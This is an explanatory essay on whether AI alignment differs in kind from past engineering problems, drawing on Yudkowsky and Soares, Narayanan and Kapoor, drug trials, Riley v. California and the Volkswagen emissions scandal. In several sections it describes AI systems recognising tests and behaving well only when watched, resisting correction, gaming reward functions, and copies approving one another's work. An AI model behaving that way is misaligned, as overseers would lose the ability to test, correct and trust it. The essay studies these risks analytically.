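# Do the distinctive features of AI alignment add up to a difference in kind?

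## The question and the features said to set AI alignment apart

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is highly capable. People who work on it disagree about how hard it is, and part of that disagreement is about what sort of problem it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that alignment combines in one system difficulties that engineers have so far met separately. Other researchers see alignment as a hard case of the work safety engineers have done for decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that AI is exceptional.

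Definitions of alignment differ in how much they require. Soares, in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, spoke of aligning an AI with its operators' goals. In *A Cursed Problem*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Yudkowsky describe the task for the most advanced systems as getting useful work out of them reliably and without a catastrophe. Yudkowsky asked for even less in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), published on MIRI's website. He would settle for a powerful AI that completes some crucial engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. So the claim that alignment is extremely hard does not depend on requiring a morally perfect machine.

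The most advanced systems in this debate are superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses nearly the same definition. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so much of the argument is about whether experience with today's systems will still apply to one.

### How training works

A modern chatbot runs on a neural network, a very large arithmetic procedure made of simple units arranged in layers. Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, compares the layers to the floors of a tall building. Text enters at the bottom as lists of numbers, each floor transforms what it receives from the floor below, and the top floor produces the output. The output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out more or less random. During training,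 the network guesses the missing last word of a stretch of text. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely.

This training goes on for months and takes in trillions of words, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Developers then usually train the network further on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. No one writes the part that handles grammar, or the part that determines whether the chatbot flatters its user. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted".

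### Six features

Six features recur in arguments that alignment is unusually hard. Most are properties of the AI systems themselves, but irretrievability is a feature of the situation in which people use the systems, and rapid change is a feature of how companies develop them.

A system is opaque when its makers cannot explain or predict its behaviour from its internal workings. Engineers can read conventional software line by line, but, as Kraus puts it, nobody can stare at 500 billion numbers and tell what behaviour they add up to. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will translate into behaviour. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have made progress. But Yudkowsky complained in *AGI Ruin* that a diagram of where a network directs its attention doesn't show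 whether the system is planning to kill people, which is the question that matters most to him.

Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how hard it is to say exactly what one wants. The difficulty gets worse when a system searches for the highest possible score, because the search can exploit whatever the objective leaves out. Yudkowsky explained how in a 2016 talk, available in abridged form as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, using the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. In his example, the broom scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The person who wants the water cares about much more than that. On the same scale, a flooded workshop might score minus ten, and a death minus a thousand or worse. The broom's score includes none of this. It also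 gives the broom no reason to stop, since one more bucket always makes it very slightly more likely that the cauldron is full.

Yudkowsky argued that the natural repair, subtracting a penalty for side effects, fails too. Suppose the penalty counts every difference from what would have happened had the system done nothing. A system tasked with curing cancer would then score best if it cured the disease and the patient died anyway.

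Even when the objective is well chosen, an AI can also learn a different goal in training. *IABIED Book Review* recounts a 2022 experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked up the coin. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same rewards throughout training, so training did not favour the goal the researchers intended.

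A strategic system can model its overseers and change its behaviour according to what it expects them to do. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page of their supplement. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of the country, and as a trial you make him mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople were watching and could still have beaten him up and denied him the job, so the trial is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. *AI safety mindset*, on the Alignment Forum, likens AI safety to computer security because that field has long dealt with intelligent opponents. In AI safety, though, the possible opponent is the product itself, and part of the job is to avoid building an opponent. In 2016, Yudkowsky described this kind of strategic behaviour as far beyond the AI of the day.

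A project has irretrievability if a serious failure would rule out another attempt. A skydiver who packs a parachute badly, for example, may get no chance to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky uses "first critical try" for the first time a system is in a position where its misalignment could be irretrievable. Developers can learn from weaker systems before that point, but on his account they can't learn from the worst errors after it, because those errors would kill them. He says people would solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries. Alignment has this feature only if a misaligned system could overpower everyone, which Kraus regards as an open question.

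Generality means that one system can do many kinds of task, including some its makers would prefer it not to do. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI's problem-solving methods carry over between tasks, just as someone who learns to drive in a red car can also drive a blue one. This argument usually appears with one about copying. People have to be trained individually, but a trained model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that making one nuclear weapon in a laboratory does not let anyone deploy 100,000 copies a week later. Copies of a model also start with the same weights, and so with the same faults.

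Rapid capability change is familiar to parents who childproof a flat for a crawling baby and then find that the baby can climb. In AI, the worry is that systems improve faster than the people in charge can adjust their precautions. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) describes capability as already advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern it. A stronger version of the worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2016 that most people found rapid gains the most controversial part of his case, but said that most of his disaster scenarios did not necessarily rely on them.

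### How the combination claim took shape

Yudkowsky gave that talk at Stanford on 5 May 2016, according to the event page for *The AI Alignment Problem*. He compared alignment to three kinds of engineering. Rockets put components under so much stress that parts break that would hold in gentler use, and he expected algorithms to break in the same way at a smarter-than-human level. Engineers may get only one chance with a space probe, because they can send it software updates but will lose it if a fault blocks those updates. Cryptographers have to assume that somebody intelligent is searching for a way through. He advised treating alignment "like a cryptographic rocket probe". The phrase already combines the three difficulties, although he used it mainly to convey how hard the work would be and how seriously to take it. His argument did not yet rely much on the lack of a precedent.

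Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long numbered list of reasons to expect failure, and in places he claims that the reasons interact. He writes that either a deadline with unlimited safe retries or a single try with unlimited time would be a grave threat to humanity by historical standards, and he thinks humanity faces both a deadline and a single try. He also expects a fast gain in capability to break many safeguards at about the same time. The list has separate entries for opacity and strategic deception.

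The fullest version is chapter 10 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "A Cursed Problem". As *IABIED Book Review* summarises the chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares keep space probes and computer security from the earlier set, and nuclear reactors now appear where rockets did. From the Chernobyl accident they draw four "curses":

- Reactions run faster than operators can respond.
- The margin between a reactor that fizzles out and one that explodes is narrow.
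- The process amplifies itself.
- The whole system is complicated enough to behave in unexpected ways.

They find a counterpart for each in AI. The self-amplifying reaction, for instance, corresponds to recursive self-improvement.

In the supplement they go further and say plainly that AI will differ from all the historical precedents. They list ten contrasts with nuclear weapons, including that a bomb does not make its own plans or improve itself, and that engineers can calculate roughly how powerful it will be before they build it. They concede that although nobody can choose the physics of a reactor, people who really understood how to build minds could choose a good deal about how an AI thinks. But they add that nobody is close to such an understanding.

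### Three answers

Some researchers think that each feature has a precedent and that known engineering extends to it. This view is mostly implicit in what they borrow from other fields. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes scholars who study nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance for lessons in managing AI risk, down to the powers of particular regulators and the design of accident-reporting systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It criticizes alignment researchers for adopting the term but straying from the practice, especially from considering hazards over a system's whole life.

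*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) grants that alignment differs sharply from ordinary AI research. Ordinary AI researchers show what a system can do on average, while alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make it do, even in the worst case. The 0.1% of test cases a system fails are therefore more informative than its score of 99.9%. But the paper still recommends comparing alignment with safety-critical engineering, where people have faced that burden of proof before.

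Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the combination of these features in one system is unprecedented. They use many analogies but say that each applies only narrowly. They write, "There is no established playbook for ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

Narayanan and Kapoor hold what is known as the normal-technology view. They offer "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Electricity and the internet also count as normal in their sense, so the term does not imply that AI is minor. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and say that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They think control techniques from cybersecurity and other computing fields apply equally to AI. Because they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized",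 they disagree even with an engineer who expects superintelligence and trusts established methods to cope with it. They present all this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

In practice, the question is whether existing safety methods need strengthening or replacing. If strengthening is enough, the field needs better testing, stricter safety cases and regulators with real powers, and most of the expertise already exists in other industries. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody has a replacement ready, and they propose an international treaty to shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. The answer may differ by method. If a system behaves well only while someone is watching, its good behaviour in tests might count for little, but restricting what it can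 access could still be useful.

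## What makes a difference one of kind rather than degree

People who say that AI differs "in kind" from earlier technology can mean three things, and each bears differently on whether existing safety methods need strengthening or replacing. They may mean that AI has a property that nothing before it had at all. They may mean that some quantity has risen smoothly past a threshold where the system starts to behave differently. Or they may mean that AI needs new methods because established ones stop working, even when people apply them more intensively. A difference in degree is a larger or smaller amount of something familiar, which people can handle by strengthening known remedies.

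Whether a technology has a new property depends a great deal on how we describe it. Walter Maner (1996), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, suggests that computers let people make an exact copy of an artifact, perhaps for the first time in history. Photocopies get worse with each generation, but a copied file matches the original bit for bit. This ability is ancient if we describe it as copying, but may well be new if we describe it as copying without any loss. Since every technology has some new property under a narrow enough description and none under a broad enough one, anyone who points to a new property still has to show why it matters.

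### A threshold in a chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons. Some of them split other nuclei, and the rest escape or are absorbed by other materials. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. If k is 0.9, 100 neutrons lead on average to 90, those 90 lead to 81, and the chain eventually dies out.

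Suppose the chain starts with a single neutron. On average it leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the total, counting the first neutron, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total, T, is the first neutron plus the same series multiplied by k, so T = 1 + kT, which rearranges to T = 1/(1 − k). That gives 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. At k = 1, every generation adds one more neutron on average, and the sum has no limit. Above 1, each generation is larger on average than the last. The thousandth generation would contain an average of about 0.00004 neutrons with k at 0.99 and about 21,000 with k at 1.01.

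A very large increase can fall short of the threshold. The Department of Energy's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a handbook on reactor theory, describes a shut-down reactor with a source that supplies 1,000 neutrons per second. The neutron level is 2,500 per second at k = 0.6 and 71,400 at k = 0.986. That is nearly 29 times as many, but in both cases the reaction would die out if the source were removed. At k = 1.01, only 0.024 higher, it would keep growing without the source.

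A nuclear chain reaction becomes self-sustaining when k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, reaches 1. The nuclei, neutrons and laws of physics are the same at k = 1 as at 0.99, so a threshold can exist even if every ingredient was already present below it. Likewise, precedents for each feature of AI alignment do not rule out a threshold. Crossing a threshold does not always require new methods either. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, lower k whether it is above or below 1. But a reaction left alone dies out only if k is below 1, and above 1 it grows.

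A threshold can also be foreseen. Dividing 1 by the total gives 1 − k, which falls in a straight line as k rises, so anyone who knows the formula and can measure the total can work out how close the reaction is to the critical point. People who expect AI to cross a threshold through recursive self-improvement have no agreed equivalent of k to measure. This makes their claim harder to test and would make any threshold harder to foresee.

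### A phone and a wallet

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the law should treat a phone like a wallet. An earlier decision, *United States v. Robinson*, allowed police to search without a warrant anything they found on a person they had lawfully arrested, which in that case was a crumpled cigarette packet. The 2014 opinion covers two arrests. Police stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags, and photographs and videos on his smartphone led to charges over an earlier shooting. In the other case, officers found the number for "my house" in the call log of Brima Wurie's flip phone and traced it to an apartment building, where they later found drugs. All nine justices agreed that police must generally get a warrant before they search a phone's data.

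Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that phones differ from other things people carry "in both a quantitative and a qualitative sense". The quantitative difference was the amount of data they held. The top-selling smartphone of the time had 16 gigabytes of storage, enough for millions of pages of text, and its records could go back years. Roberts illustrated the qualitative difference with browsing histories and with location records that can reconstruct a person's movements to the minute.

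Roberts also argued that a phone holds addresses, prescriptions, bank statements and videos in one place, and that together they reveal much more than any of them does alone. California had suggested that police could look at anything on a phone that had a paper or other pre-digital counterpart, a test that a great many items would pass individually. But Roberts found it implausible that Riley would have carried video tapes, photo albums and an address book in his pockets all at once, so precedents for searching each item separately did not justify searching them all together.

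Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about AI has the same form. This form of argument works well for phones because anyone can see how a bank statement and a location record reveal more together. The claim that the features of AI also make one another worse needs its own evidence.

The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States*, filed in Wurie's case, concedes that a phone can hold more than a suitcase, a diary or a purse. But the department said that this "quantitative difference" did not call for a special constitutional rule, because most of the types of information on phones were not new. Someone arrested forty years earlier might have had financial records in a briefcase or a prescription in a purse. Detailed location records fitted this argument badly, and the department asked the Court to leave them for a case that involved them. It added that phones had been in common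 use for well over a decade and nobody had produced a record of police abusing phone searches.

As a fallback, the Department of Justice proposed limiting officers to the parts of a phone where they had reason to expect relevant evidence. This would have strengthened the old remedy instead of replacing it. Roberts rejected the idea because the permitted categories would cover a great deal of information, and officers could not always tell in advance what each part of the phone contained.

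The case is hard to explain by a new property or a threshold alone. Wurie's phone was simple, the officers had looked mainly at its call log, and Roberts named no number of gigabytes at which a search becomes unreasonable. The reason the old rule had been acceptable arguably mattered more. Searching someone's pockets was a limited intrusion because pockets are small. Carrying months of letters and pictures would have required a trunk, which police already needed a warrant to search. Once a pocket could hold more private records than a house, the rule no longer kept searches limited.

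So the Court needed a different method for phones, and it chose the warrant, which is older than the United States. When one method fails, a suitable replacement may already be in use elsewhere.

At least one new property of the phones needed only a simple response. An accomplice could erase a phone from a distance while it sat in a police station, which nobody could do to a diary. The Court suggested that police switch the phone off, remove its battery or put it in a foil bag that blocks radio waves. The government thought automatic locking and encryption were the bigger problem, but Roberts doubted that officers would often reach a phone before it locked.

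### Whether computer ethics is unique

Philosophers had been arguing about computers in a similar way since the 1980s. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), James Moor argued that computers are revolutionary because of their "logical malleability", meaning that people can shape a computer to do any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. He rejected other explanations because they also apply to things nobody calls revolutionary. Pencils, like computers, are cheap and abundant, and electric can openers have also become smaller, faster and easier to use.

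Moor thought this would keep producing "policy vacuums", in which people have new choices but no adequate policy for making them. Often the concepts are missing too. Before deciding how to protect a computer program, lawmakers have to decide whether it is an idea that nobody can own, an expression that copyright covers or a process that someone can patent. Moor did not think every problem involving a computer was of this kind. Stealing a computer from an office, for example, is an ordinary theft that people already know how to judge.

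Maner set a stricter test. He had once included problems that computers merely aggravate, but by 1996 he no longer thought these deserved special status. He counted a problem as unique only if it had no satisfactory analogy with another kind of machine, meaning an analogy that lets people carry over their moral intuitions about that machine. One of his examples is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that counted days from the start of 1900 and stored the count in a space that could hold no number above 32,767. The whole system collapsed on 19 September 1989, when the count reached 32,768.

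A car's odometer also runs out of digits, but Maner rejects the comparison because the car keeps going when the odometer returns to zero, while the hospital's counter was connected to the rest of the system. He has a point about how tightly software connects its parts, but a case can pass his test for uniqueness just because nobody has looked very hard for analogies. A blown main fuse, for example, is a small failure that can stop a whole machine. Even if nothing mechanical ever failed quite like the hospital's system, the moral question seems to be the usual one of who should have checked.

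The philosopher Herman Tavani, who reviewed the uniqueness debate in 2002, distinguished between what is unique about a technology and what is unique about the ethical issues it raises, according to course notes from WelTec, a polytechnic in New Zealand. He objected to the argument that because computers have unique features and raise ethical issues, some of those issues must be unique. This is a fallacy because the issues may have nothing to do with the unique features.

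Arguments about AI can go wrong by inferring a new kind of problem from a new property. Suppose AI systems are the first products to have learned to detect when their makers are testing them, without anyone programming them to. That property would be new, but it would make alignment a new kind of technical problem only if it defeated the methods people would otherwise use, and showing that it does would take a further argument.

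The reverse inference also fails, because a problem can need new methods even when nothing about it is new. Maner gives an example without drawing this conclusion. A short program that reads in a name and an address, each 20 characters long, and a ten-digit phone number has about 10⁶⁶ possible inputs. If Noah had started testing them when he stepped off the ark, at a trillion per second, he would be less than one percent finished today. Engineers can check every position of a light switch, but here, only because there are so many inputs, they have to test boundary values and a few inputs that they believe to be representative.

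The replacement has its own weakness, because it relies on similar inputs producing similar results. Maner quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that changing a single bit can have drastic consequences. The Soviet Mars probe Phobos 1 tumbled out of control in space because a command was missing one character.

Some of the disagreement in computer ethics came from the word "unique" itself. The first possible meaning that *Foundational issues in information ethics* lists is that some acts involving computers have ethical qualities no other acts have. Hardly anything could meet that standard, since words like "obligatory" and "permissible" are supposed to cover all acts. In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, Deborah Johnson (2001) asked the more practical question of whether computers require a "new ethics" or only present old issues in a new guise. According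 to Queensborough Community College's *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values*, she argued that several features of computing, individually or together, produce issues that amount to something unique.

### Vague boundaries

No one can say exactly how many gigabytes of records carried in a pocket would be too revealing, or how many inputs would make checking every case hopeless. One might conclude that these are only differences of degree, and that people are just arguing about where to draw the line.

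This is the reasoning behind the sorites paradox. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then repeating the step often enough makes a single grain a heap. Philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, but hardly anyone accepts the conclusion. Noon differs from midnight even though dusk has no exact end. Likewise, 10⁶⁶ inputs are clearly too many to check and two are not, even if the cases in between are unclear. Other boundaries are exact, such as k = 1, below which a chain reaction dies out.

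When a boundary is vague, people who need a rule still have to draw a line somewhere, and it will look arbitrary up close. In a separate opinion in *Riley*, also on FindLaw, Justice Samuel Alito imagined two suspects. One has a paper phone bill in his pocket that lists an incriminating call, and the other has the same call in his phone's log. Police may read the bill without a warrant but not the log. Alito called such results anomalies but accepted the rule because officers need clear instructions and he saw no workable alternative. The Department of Justice made much the same defence of the line it preferred, between objects on a person and objects within reach, writing that such rules "can seem arbitrary at the margins".

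Vagueness is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the distinction to give advice. A developer who is told that safety methods will have to change once AI systems are strategic enough still doesn't know what to do about the next model. One sensible response is to draw the line early and accept some unnecessary caution, if drawing it too late would do far more harm.

### Choosing safety methods

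For choosing safety methods, the most important sense of "difference in kind" is the need for new methods. New properties and thresholds matter to the extent that they stop a method from working. Every method depends on certain conditions; a pre-release test, for example, is informative only if the system behaves roughly the same way after release. So for each method, one can ask what conditions it needs, whether features of the system, alone or together, remove them, and whether using more of the method would compensate.

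A simplified calculation shows how a difference of degree can become one of kind. Suppose an AI system misbehaves in one out of every thousand situations, and testers pick situations at random. On average, they will need 1,000 tests to see one failure. Now suppose the system recognises a fraction r of the tests as tests and always behaves well in those. The testers will then need 1/(1 − r) times as many tests, which is the chain reaction formula with r in place of k. If the system recognises 90% of the tests, they need 10,000, and if it recognises 99%, they need 100,000. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests will reveal a failure.

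At 90%, the testers can cope by running more tests, which is expensive but familiar. At 100%, more tests of the same sort are useless, so the testers would have to disguise them better, which lowers r, or use a method that does not depend on how the system behaves in tests, such as restricting what it can access. Somewhere in between, they run out of money or time, at a point that depends on their budget. Real systems will be less clear-cut, since a model that recognises a test may still misbehave in it. But the example shows how a difference in degree can grow until a method is no longer worth using.

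In the example, a system that recognises every test defeats ordinary testing, but restrictions on its access may still hold if it cannot find a way around them. So whether alignment is a different kind of problem depends on which methods we mean. A useful claim would be that a particular feature, or combination of features, defeats a particular method, and that no practical amount of strengthening will fix that method.

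Two people can agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it poses a new kind of problem. Suppose both accept that the system recognises 99% of its tests as tests, that testing it properly costs a hundred times as much as usual, and that access restrictions work. One calls this a hard case of product testing, because the remedy is more testing. The other calls it a new kind of problem, because nobody programmed the system to spot tests. If they would choose the same safeguards, they disagree only about words. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid some of this disagreement by declining to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

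If the two would choose different safeguards, they may expect different things of the next system, for instance that it will recognise every test or find its way around the restrictions. In that case they can argue about the prediction. Or they may agree on the predictions too and differ over how much risk is acceptable. In *Riley*, the government and the Court agreed about how much a phone could hold but gave different weight to privacy and to the needs of the police, and no further fact about phones would have settled that disagreement.

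## Engineering precedents for each feature taken alone

Every feature in the argument about alignment has appeared before in engineering, medicine or business, where people have found ways to manage it. How well those methods can work for AI depends on whether the conditions they rely on still hold.

### Drugs that nobody can explain

Psychiatrists have used lithium to treat mania for more than seventy years, and pharmacologists still disagree about how it works. Drugs like this are a minority, but not a tiny one. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) lists the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2013 and 2023, and for 12 of the 424 that its European counterpart approved. *Network Analysis of Drug–target Interactions* instead counts drugs that act on an unknown molecule in the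 body, and finds 61 among the 361 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2015.

Regulators can accept such drugs because they can test whether a drug works without knowing how it works. They require trials in stages. Phase I usually gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to look for harm and choose the dose. Phase II tries it on perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group, often thousands. More people get the drug only if the previous stage went well, so a bad drug usually hurts few people.

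Most drugs fail. According to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses a data vendor's figures for 2014 to 2023, 47% of drugs get through Phase I, 28% of the remainder through Phase II and 55% of those through Phase III. Of the drugs whose makers then apply for approval, 92% reach the market. Multiplying the four rates gives the overall chance of success:

0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.067

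About 67 of every 1,000 drugs that enter Phase I reach patients, according to Norstella, a failure rate of about 93%. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, put the failure rate since the 1960s at between 80% and 91%, and attribute 77% of the failures to biological causes such as toxicity or lack of effect. Some of them work for groups that oppose animal testing, and they use the figures to argue that animal tests are poor predictors of human reactions, but Norstella's failure rate is even higher than theirs. All these drugs had looked promising in the laboratory, so the trials caught many problems that earlier tests and theory had missed.

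Few approved drugs are later withdrawn from the market. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* cites a withdrawal rate of less than 2% for FDA approvals between 1950 and 2011, and *Drug safety* gives about 2% for developed countries since the 1960s. The rate was somewhat higher in Canada, where *How safe are new drugs?* counts 22 withdrawals among the 528 new drugs approved from 1990 to 2009, 19 of them for safety reasons. Withdrawals understate how often safety problems are found after approval, because regulators add warnings more often than they ban drugs. About a third of the new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed a significant safety action, according to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*.

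Drug trials can miss rare harms because they enroll too few patients. If a side effect strikes a fraction p of patients, the chance that none of n patients in a trial has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So a trial of 3,000 people in which nobody suffers liver failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 5,000, a trial of that size will more often than not have no cases, and about 2,000 of the next ten million patients will suffer liver failure.

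AI developers can copy this remedy by releasing a model to a few users first and watching what happens. The remedy works for drugs whose mechanism is unknown partly because a drug's effects don't depend on whether it is being tested. The drug also stays the same for as long as doctors prescribe it, whereas a developer who updates a model has in effect changed the drug. And if a drug proves harmful in Phase I, it harms only the volunteers. An opaque AI system that met all these conditions would be in much the same position as lithium, which doctors prescribe without fully understanding how it works.

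### Attackers outside the product

Computer security has the most experience with intelligent opponents. Two of its remedies are patching and layered defence. In patching, somebody finds a flaw, the software's maker writes a correction and users install it. Layered defence puts several obstacles in an attacker's way, such as firewalls, limited permissions, monitoring and backups. Suppose an attack has to get through three layers and each stops nine attacks in ten. If the layers fail independently, one attack in a thousand succeeds. But if the same stolen password opens all three, the extra layers add no protection against anyone who has it.

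Patching works slowly. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a patch for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The patch worked, but many people still hadn't installed it eight weeks later, when the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment, used the flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The UK's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England.

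Even so, the disaster was recoverable. Hospitals cancelled appointments, restored their files and installed the patch. Security as a whole depends on this kind of recovery, because defenders often learn of a flaw only when someone uses it. To recover, they must survive the first attack and control the machine they are repairing.

Patches also depend on the system not resisting them. Windows did not try to block the patch for the vulnerability that WannaCry exploited. An AI system might have goals that lead it to resist correction, so a closer precedent has to come from cases where the system was already compromised when engineers tried to fix it.

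### Products and employees that deceive

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. It used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. The cars cleaned their exhaust properly during a test, but on the road some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

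Volkswagen's diesel cars limited their emissions properly only when their software detected a test, so a product that behaves well only under examination is not new with AI. Researchers from West Virginia University exposed the problem by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on the road. The software did not recognise this as a test because Volkswagen's engineers had given it a fixed set of clues, and it couldn't look for signs of a new kind of test. Some engineers also knew about the trick, and prosecutors could charge them. If a model learned to behave this way in training, there might be nobody who knew about it and could confess.

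Employees come closer, because they can work out when someone is checking. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991, and the authorities did not arrest him until 1994. His finances, which he had guarded less carefully, helped investigators identify him. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and investigators noticed that deposits in his bank accounts tended to follow his meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

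Employers guard against dishonest staff mostly by checking applicants' pasts, limiting what each person can reach, requiring two people to approve a large payment and auditing the books, rather than by reading people's minds. A good deal of dishonesty persists despite these controls. Members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, surveyed for its 2024 *Report to the Nations*, typically estimated that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud by their own staff. The typical fraud in the report's cases had gone on for a year before anyone detected it, and 43% of the cases came to light through a tip.

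So insiders are a precedent for strategic behaviour, and several of the controls used against them carry over to AI. Restricting access, for example, protects a company whether or not the employee is honest. The two-person rule carries over less well, because it assumes that the second person is unlikely to want what the first one wants. Having one copy of an AI model approve another's work may be more like letting an employee approve their own. Tips depend on colleagues who report out of conscience or resentment. Employees also fear prison, and their managers can usually follow what they are doing, whereas overseers might not be able to follow a system much more capable than they are.

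In other respects the AI developer has an easier job than an employer. A developer can put the same model through a thousand slightly different temptations, each time with no memory of the others, and compare what it does, which no employer can do with an employee. The developer can also record everything the model writes and go back to last month's version if this month's turns out badly. Any of these powers would have helped the CIA with Ames. How useful they are depends on whether the model can tell a staged temptation from a real one.

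### Contracts that leave things out

Even employees who are not spies have aims of their own, and their instructions never cover everything. Economists call the first difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent who wants somewhat different things and knows more than the principal about what he is actually doing. The second is that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation or afford to write them all down.

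Paying for results can narrow the gap between the two sets of aims. In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), Edward Lazear studied Safelite, a company that replaced car windscreens. When it switched from hourly wages to pay per windscreen, output per worker rose by 44%. Lazear attributed about half of that to the same people working harder and most of the rest to changes in who joined and who left. Installers paid this way might rush, so Safelite made them redo their botched jobs without pay. It could do this because it could trace a leaking windscreen to the person who had fitted it.

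The same incentive does harm where the company cannot trace or measure the damage. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured parts pull effort away from the others. A fixed wage may then be better. Their example was teachers, who might drill pupils for tests and neglect their curiosity. The enchanted broom in Yudkowsky's talk is an extreme case of this problem, since its score measures only the water in the cauldron.

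Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training, is a kind of incomplete contract. They discuss a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and whose designer did not think about a vase that now stands in the way. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around it. The employment contract doesn't mention vases either, but the worker is also guided by laws, customs, a sense of what the boss would say and the prospect of losing the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend building AI that can use this same context to fill the gaps in its instructions.

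Part of that has since happened without anyone setting out to do it. A chatbot trained on trillions of words has learned that people don't like having their vases broken. The remaining question is whether a system acts on what it has learned when its training has rewarded something else. Enforcement helps get people to act on what they know. Courts and employers can take away money, freedom or reputation, which deters anyone who values them. Lawyers call defendants "judgment-proof" if they own too little to pay damages, and such defendants have less reason to be careful. An AI system may be judgment-proof more thoroughly, unless its makers know what it values.

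### Machines out of reach

Viking 1 landed on Mars on 20 July 1976 and was still sending pictures and weather data six years later. By January 1982, three of its four batteries were losing capacity. Mudgway (1983) describes what followed in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, written for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission for NASA. On the advice of battery experts, the engineers wrote new instructions to discharge the batteries to a set voltage instead of for a set time. A ground station in Australia sent the instructions on 19 November 1982. The lander was then due to transmit, but no signal arrived.

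The team first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. A week later they discovered that the new battery instructions had gone into the computer memory that held the directions for pointing the main antenna at Earth. The antenna kept moving, but it was taking its angles from battery settings, so it would face Earth only by luck. NASA's page on the mission also attributes the failure to a faulty command but says that the lander operated until 11 November. Mudgway's day-by-day log supports the later date and is the better evidence.

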